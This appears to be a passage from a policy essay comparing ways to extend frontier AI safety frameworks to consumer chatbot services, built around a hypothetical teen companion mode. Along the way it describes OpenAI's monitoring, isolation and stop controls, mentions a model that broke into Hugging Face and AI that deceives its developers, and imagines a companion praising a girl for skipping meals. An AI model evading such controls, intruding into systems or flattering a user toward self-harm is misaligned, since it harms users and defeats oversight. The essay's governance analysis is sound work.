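OpenAI has already moved partly beyond testing the model alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the company trains the model to behave as intended, restricts the files and networks it can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what the model does.

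In research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. Frontier models train without internet access. A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not researchers built a stop function into their own programs.

Employees then start using the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI treats this as a major change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model tends to behave. A public release requires further tests, including some by outsiders for the most capable models.

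Before a model moves to the next stage, both it and its safeguards must pass a review. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. The Safety Advisory Group can check these decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

This is a useful precedent because OpenAI reviews the model again when it moves from an isolated environment to employees' computers, even though the weights may be identical. It does so because the model's users and access have changed. A company could apply the same reasoning when it opens a product to children.

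OpenAI's policy on incidents would also suit a consumer service. The company investigates a failed safeguard even if nobody was harmed, and discloses the failure where it considers this possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

But OpenAI has not extended the process to more kinds of harm. Its investigations after release, described earlier, cover misuse and model misbehaviour, not emotional dependence. The three stages also end with public release, so opening an existing service to thirteen-year-olds a year later would not move the model to a new stage.

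### A companion mode for teenagers

Suppose a company runs a general chatbot and adds two features without changing the model. Long-term memory keeps notes about a user for as long as the account exists. Companion mode gives the chatbot a name and an affectionate persona, and lets it send the first message. The company offers both features to users aged 13 to 17.

In March, a fourteen-year-old tells her AI companion that she has stopped eating lunch and feels proud of her self-control. The software saves a short note that she is proud of her discipline. In May, the companion brings up the note and congratulates her. A tester who saw only the May conversation would find the reply harmless.

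OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT for Teens is a partial parallel, since it changed the service for one age group without a separate model. OpenAI was then facing a string of lawsuits over harm to young people or their deaths, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). But OpenAI presented the product as a protection for teenagers, while the invented companion mode is meant to make them more attached.

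None of the frameworks compared earlier would clearly require a new assessment before this launch. There are at least four ways to change that.

### Adding service harms to the existing framework

The simplest way to extend the frameworks is to add a category such as emotional dependence among minors to the list that now includes biological weapons and cyberattacks. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collects related criticisms from researchers, who have asked companies to cover more kinds of risk, include today's risks and consider the settings in which people use their models.

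Some of these researchers also suggest using Delphi studies and fishbone diagrams to find risks that a framework has missed. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others wrote. A fishbone diagram starts with a bad outcome and branches back to its possible causes. For the girl who stopped eating lunch, the branches might include the misleading note, a persona that praises too readily and the lack of an alert to her parents.

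A new category would achieve nothing if the company defined its threshold by the model's abilities. The model hasn't changed, so it would get the same result as before and companion mode would pass. The threshold would have to describe a use instead, such as a service that remembers minors between conversations and presents itself as their friend. Anthropic's threshold for AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily already describes a use.

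Once the service met that description, staff would simulate friendships lasting several weeks with memory turned on, and child psychiatrists would grade the results. Companion mode would then need approval from the committee and executives who approve models, just as a dangerous model would. One objection is that these decision-makers might know much more about pathogens than about fourteen-year-olds.

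### A second framework for services

The company could instead keep its existing framework unchanged and write another for services, with separate staff and a lower threshold for severity. OpenAI already has two frameworks for catastrophic risk, and notes that one of them, the Preparedness Framework, does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. The newer one, the Frontier Governance Framework, names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the entity responsible for complying with the law in Europe and OpenAI OpCo LLC as the one responsible in California, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

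A framework for services could list what needs approval before launch, such as memory that carries over between conversations, affectionate personas, unprompted messages, and any product for minors. Companion mode would need approval on all four grounds.

The company would then test the complete service, checking whether an adult account stays open to a child who mentions being thirteen, how quickly alerts reach parents, and what happens to a note about skipped meals after two months. Outsiders have already shown that such testing is practical. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of its products in October, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). A framework could require such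 reports on a fixed schedule and specify their contents.

A named executive would decide whether to launch, and child-safety staff who disagreed could appeal to the board. This would fill the gap in responsibility for product launches described in the previous section.

The main risk of having two documents is that some problems could be handled under neither. For example, if the model becomes less careful as a user's saved notes accumulate, the product team may call this a flaw in the model, while the model team may reply that the model is below every threshold.

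### Linking the model and the service

A third design would require a company to reassess a service's safety whenever the service gains a new feature or audience, or the company observes a high rate of harm.

Safety cases are a natural basis for extending the frameworks to services. Each one applies to a particular use in a particular setting, as McDermid and colleagues point out, so a change in either can undermine it. In many industries, engineers start the case early and revise it throughout the system's life. Pistillo wants AI companies to prepare safety cases at several milestones and use the results to update both their safeguards and their policies.

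Suppose the company argues in its chatbot's safety case that the users are adults and that each conversation starts afresh, so a harmful pattern can't build up for long. Both claims become false when companion mode launches. The company would need a new case that covered the age checks, the parental alerts and the model's behaviour over months of saved notes. The model's safety team and the executive responsible for the product would have to approve it.

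After launch, the company would monitor how often teenagers showed signs of severe dependence. Suppose the monthly rate is 0.1% among teenagers who use the ordinary chatbot and 0.15% among similar teenagers in companion mode. With 250,000 users in each group, the company would expect about 250 cases a month with the ordinary chatbot and 375 in companion mode. Chance would typically change the difference by about 25, so a gap of 125 would be clear evidence of a problem. With only 5,000 users in each group, the company would expect 5 and 7.5 cases, and it couldn't distinguish that gap from chance.

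So a trigger based on observed harm can work for a large service but not for a small trial. Even on the large service, about 125 more teenagers would have shown signs of severe dependence in that month than with the ordinary chatbot, so the company would still need to assess the mode before launch.

This design also has to work for services that change every day. Staff would soon treat the assessment as a formality if every change reopened it, but if only large changes did, a company could turn an assistant into a companion through a series of small ones. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers have traditionally examined updates less closely than the original system. A regular review of all changes together, like Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports, would help catch the cumulative effect of small changes.

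### Regulating the company as a whole

The other designs all depend on what a company chooses to write in its framework. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) instead proposes a law that would apply to large AI developers as organisations, rather than to particular models or uses. Such a law might cover any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing power. The paper estimates that only five to ten American firms develop frontier systems.

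Their case against rules for models starts with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more time reasoning after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Training compute is also hard to count. Lawmakers would have to decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data.

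Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to rules for particular uses, which can be at least as burdensome as rules for models because the cost of compliance may discourage businesses from adopting AI. They point to finance and insurance, where American regulators often supervise whole companies because risky products change quickly. A regulator of AI developers could likewise examine activities unrelated to any one model, such as how a company guards against sabotage by its own staff.

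Under this approach, the company's spending would already have brought it under supervision, so companion mode would not trigger anything. A regulator with a broad enough remit could ask for the launch assessment, interview the staff who objected and look for a pattern across the company's products, without first having to decide whether memory is part of the model.

But the proposal does not give the regulator this remit. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit the remit to new kinds of risk from the most advanced systems, such as large cyberattacks and AI that deceives its developers. They leave the detailed duties open and accept that harmful uses may need other laws. As written, the proposal would probably not cover a companion mode that works just as well with an older model.

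It would also miss the small operator that rents a model, and adding a rule only for operators could reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the source of the previous section's argument about outsourced safety, gives an example in which three firms adapt one developer's model for different fields. Regulating only those three firms reduced safety in two of the fields. Regulating the developer as well avoided this.

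| Design | What triggers action | Evidence | Who decides | Result for companion mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New risk categories | A threshold, which must describe a use | Simulated friendships graded by experts | The committee and executives who approve models | Held back only if the threshold covers use |
| Second framework | A listed feature or a product for minors | Tests of the complete service | A named executive, with appeal to the board | Needs approval before launch |
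| Linked assessments | A new feature, a new audience or too much observed harm | A revised safety case and monitoring | The model and product teams jointly | New assessment before launch and perhaps again afterwards |
| Company-level law | The company's size or spending | Records of its procedures and decisions | A regulator | Outside the proposal unless lawmakers broaden it |

### Would companies lose their focus on catastrophe?

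Anthropic keeps its policy narrow to avoid covering "every obligation we face". This objection is serious because services constantly produce complaints, news stories and lawsuits, which a possible future pandemic does not. A committee responsible for both would probably spend most of its time on whatever was in the news. It might also get used to granting exceptions for product launches and then grant one where the risk involved a weapon.

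These are good reasons not to add service harms to the existing list, but much weaker reasons to reject a second framework with its own experts. Some competition for attention would remain, because the same chief executive may make the final decision under both. A linked design would also take up some of the model team's time, so the company would have to choose its triggers carefully.

However, a narrow framework doesn't guarantee attention to catastrophic risk. OpenAI's framework left out emotional dependence, and the company still failed to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face.

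### Is there a sensible limit for diffuse harm?

People disagree about how many teenagers may become dependent on a chatbot before its operator must act, whereas almost everyone agrees that an engineered pandemic would be unacceptable and the argument is mostly about how likely it is. Some attachment to a chatbot may be harmless or help a lonely child through a bad year. Even clinicians often disagree about whether a single reply was acceptable. A company that sets its own limit can choose one it already meets, and a limit of zero could rule out products that do much more good than harm.

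*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies state the maximum risk they will accept and measure it with key risk indicators, which track the danger, and key control indicators, which track how well the safeguards work. A company that can't reach the required level of control should pause development or deployment.

People can agree on controls even if they disagree about dependence. For example, the company could promise that parents will receive an alert within an hour in at least 95% of serious cases. If testers ran 59 independent cases and every alert arrived on time, they could support that claim with 95% confidence. The company could also promise that companion mode will leave teenagers no worse off than the ordinary chatbot does. Testing this would require comparing the two, but not setting an absolute limit on harm.

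These promises would not settle how much dependence is acceptable in return for a given amount of comfort. That is a value judgement a company shouldn't make alone. OpenAI has called for an international institute on AI safety for young people, which could propose common limits if it were independent of the companies. The lack of an agreed figure is a poor reason to have no rule, since companies wrote thresholds for catastrophes without agreeing on one.

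### Doesn't consumer law already do this?

Courts can award damages for defective products, states can sue over misleading claims, and several laws already regulate chatbots or large online services. These laws carry penalties, which a company's own framework lacks. Elected lawmakers also have a better claim than a chief executive to decide whether children should have AI companions. If every company added its own rules on top of these laws, a small child-safety team might spend its time describing the same risk in several formats.

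Existing law only partly overlaps with frameworks extended to services. Lawsuits usually follow an injury. California's companion chatbot law would not require a company to test a companion mode before launch, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires only the largest services to assess risks before launching some new functions.

A company could reduce paperwork by using one assessment for several purposes. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet both Californian and European requirements, and a framework for services could do the same for child safety and consumer protection laws. The objection about democratic authority has no such practical answer. A company's framework can add to the law, but it is no reason for lawmakers to leave the decision to the company.

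### Promises that companies can withdraw

Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision is the clearest evidence for the last objection. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version removed that commitment. The old promise was always conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones, but many readers took it as binding.

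ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers, including Anthropic, has abandoned or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. It adds that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counts three states with laws on safety frameworks, but a law that makes a company publish and follow its own rules may still let it choose weak ones.

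A strict rule can also discourage honesty. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that its old thresholds gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached one, because doing so would require very costly safeguards or a pause. Similarly, if companion mode made a lot of money and the company had promised to withdraw it once severe dependence reached 0.15%, staff would have a strong reason to define dependence so that the rate came out at 0.14%.

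Williams and Freund are less pessimistic about the change than they were at first. They would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would break under pressure. They also value the new Risk Reports, although Anthropic still largely assesses itself. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but it gives little reassurance to anyone who was relying on the pause.

Promises about services may be easier to keep. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause mainly because of competition. It argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. A company that delays a companion mode for three months may lose subscribers to a rival, but it keeps its models, its researchers and its place at the frontier, so it would have a weaker excuse for breaking its promise.

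The company could make a rule on products for minors harder to withdraw by requiring a board vote and several months' public notice before relaxing it. Parents and regulators would then have time to oppose the change. But the board could also repeal the notice period, so only a law or a contract that someone else can enforce would fully answer the objection.
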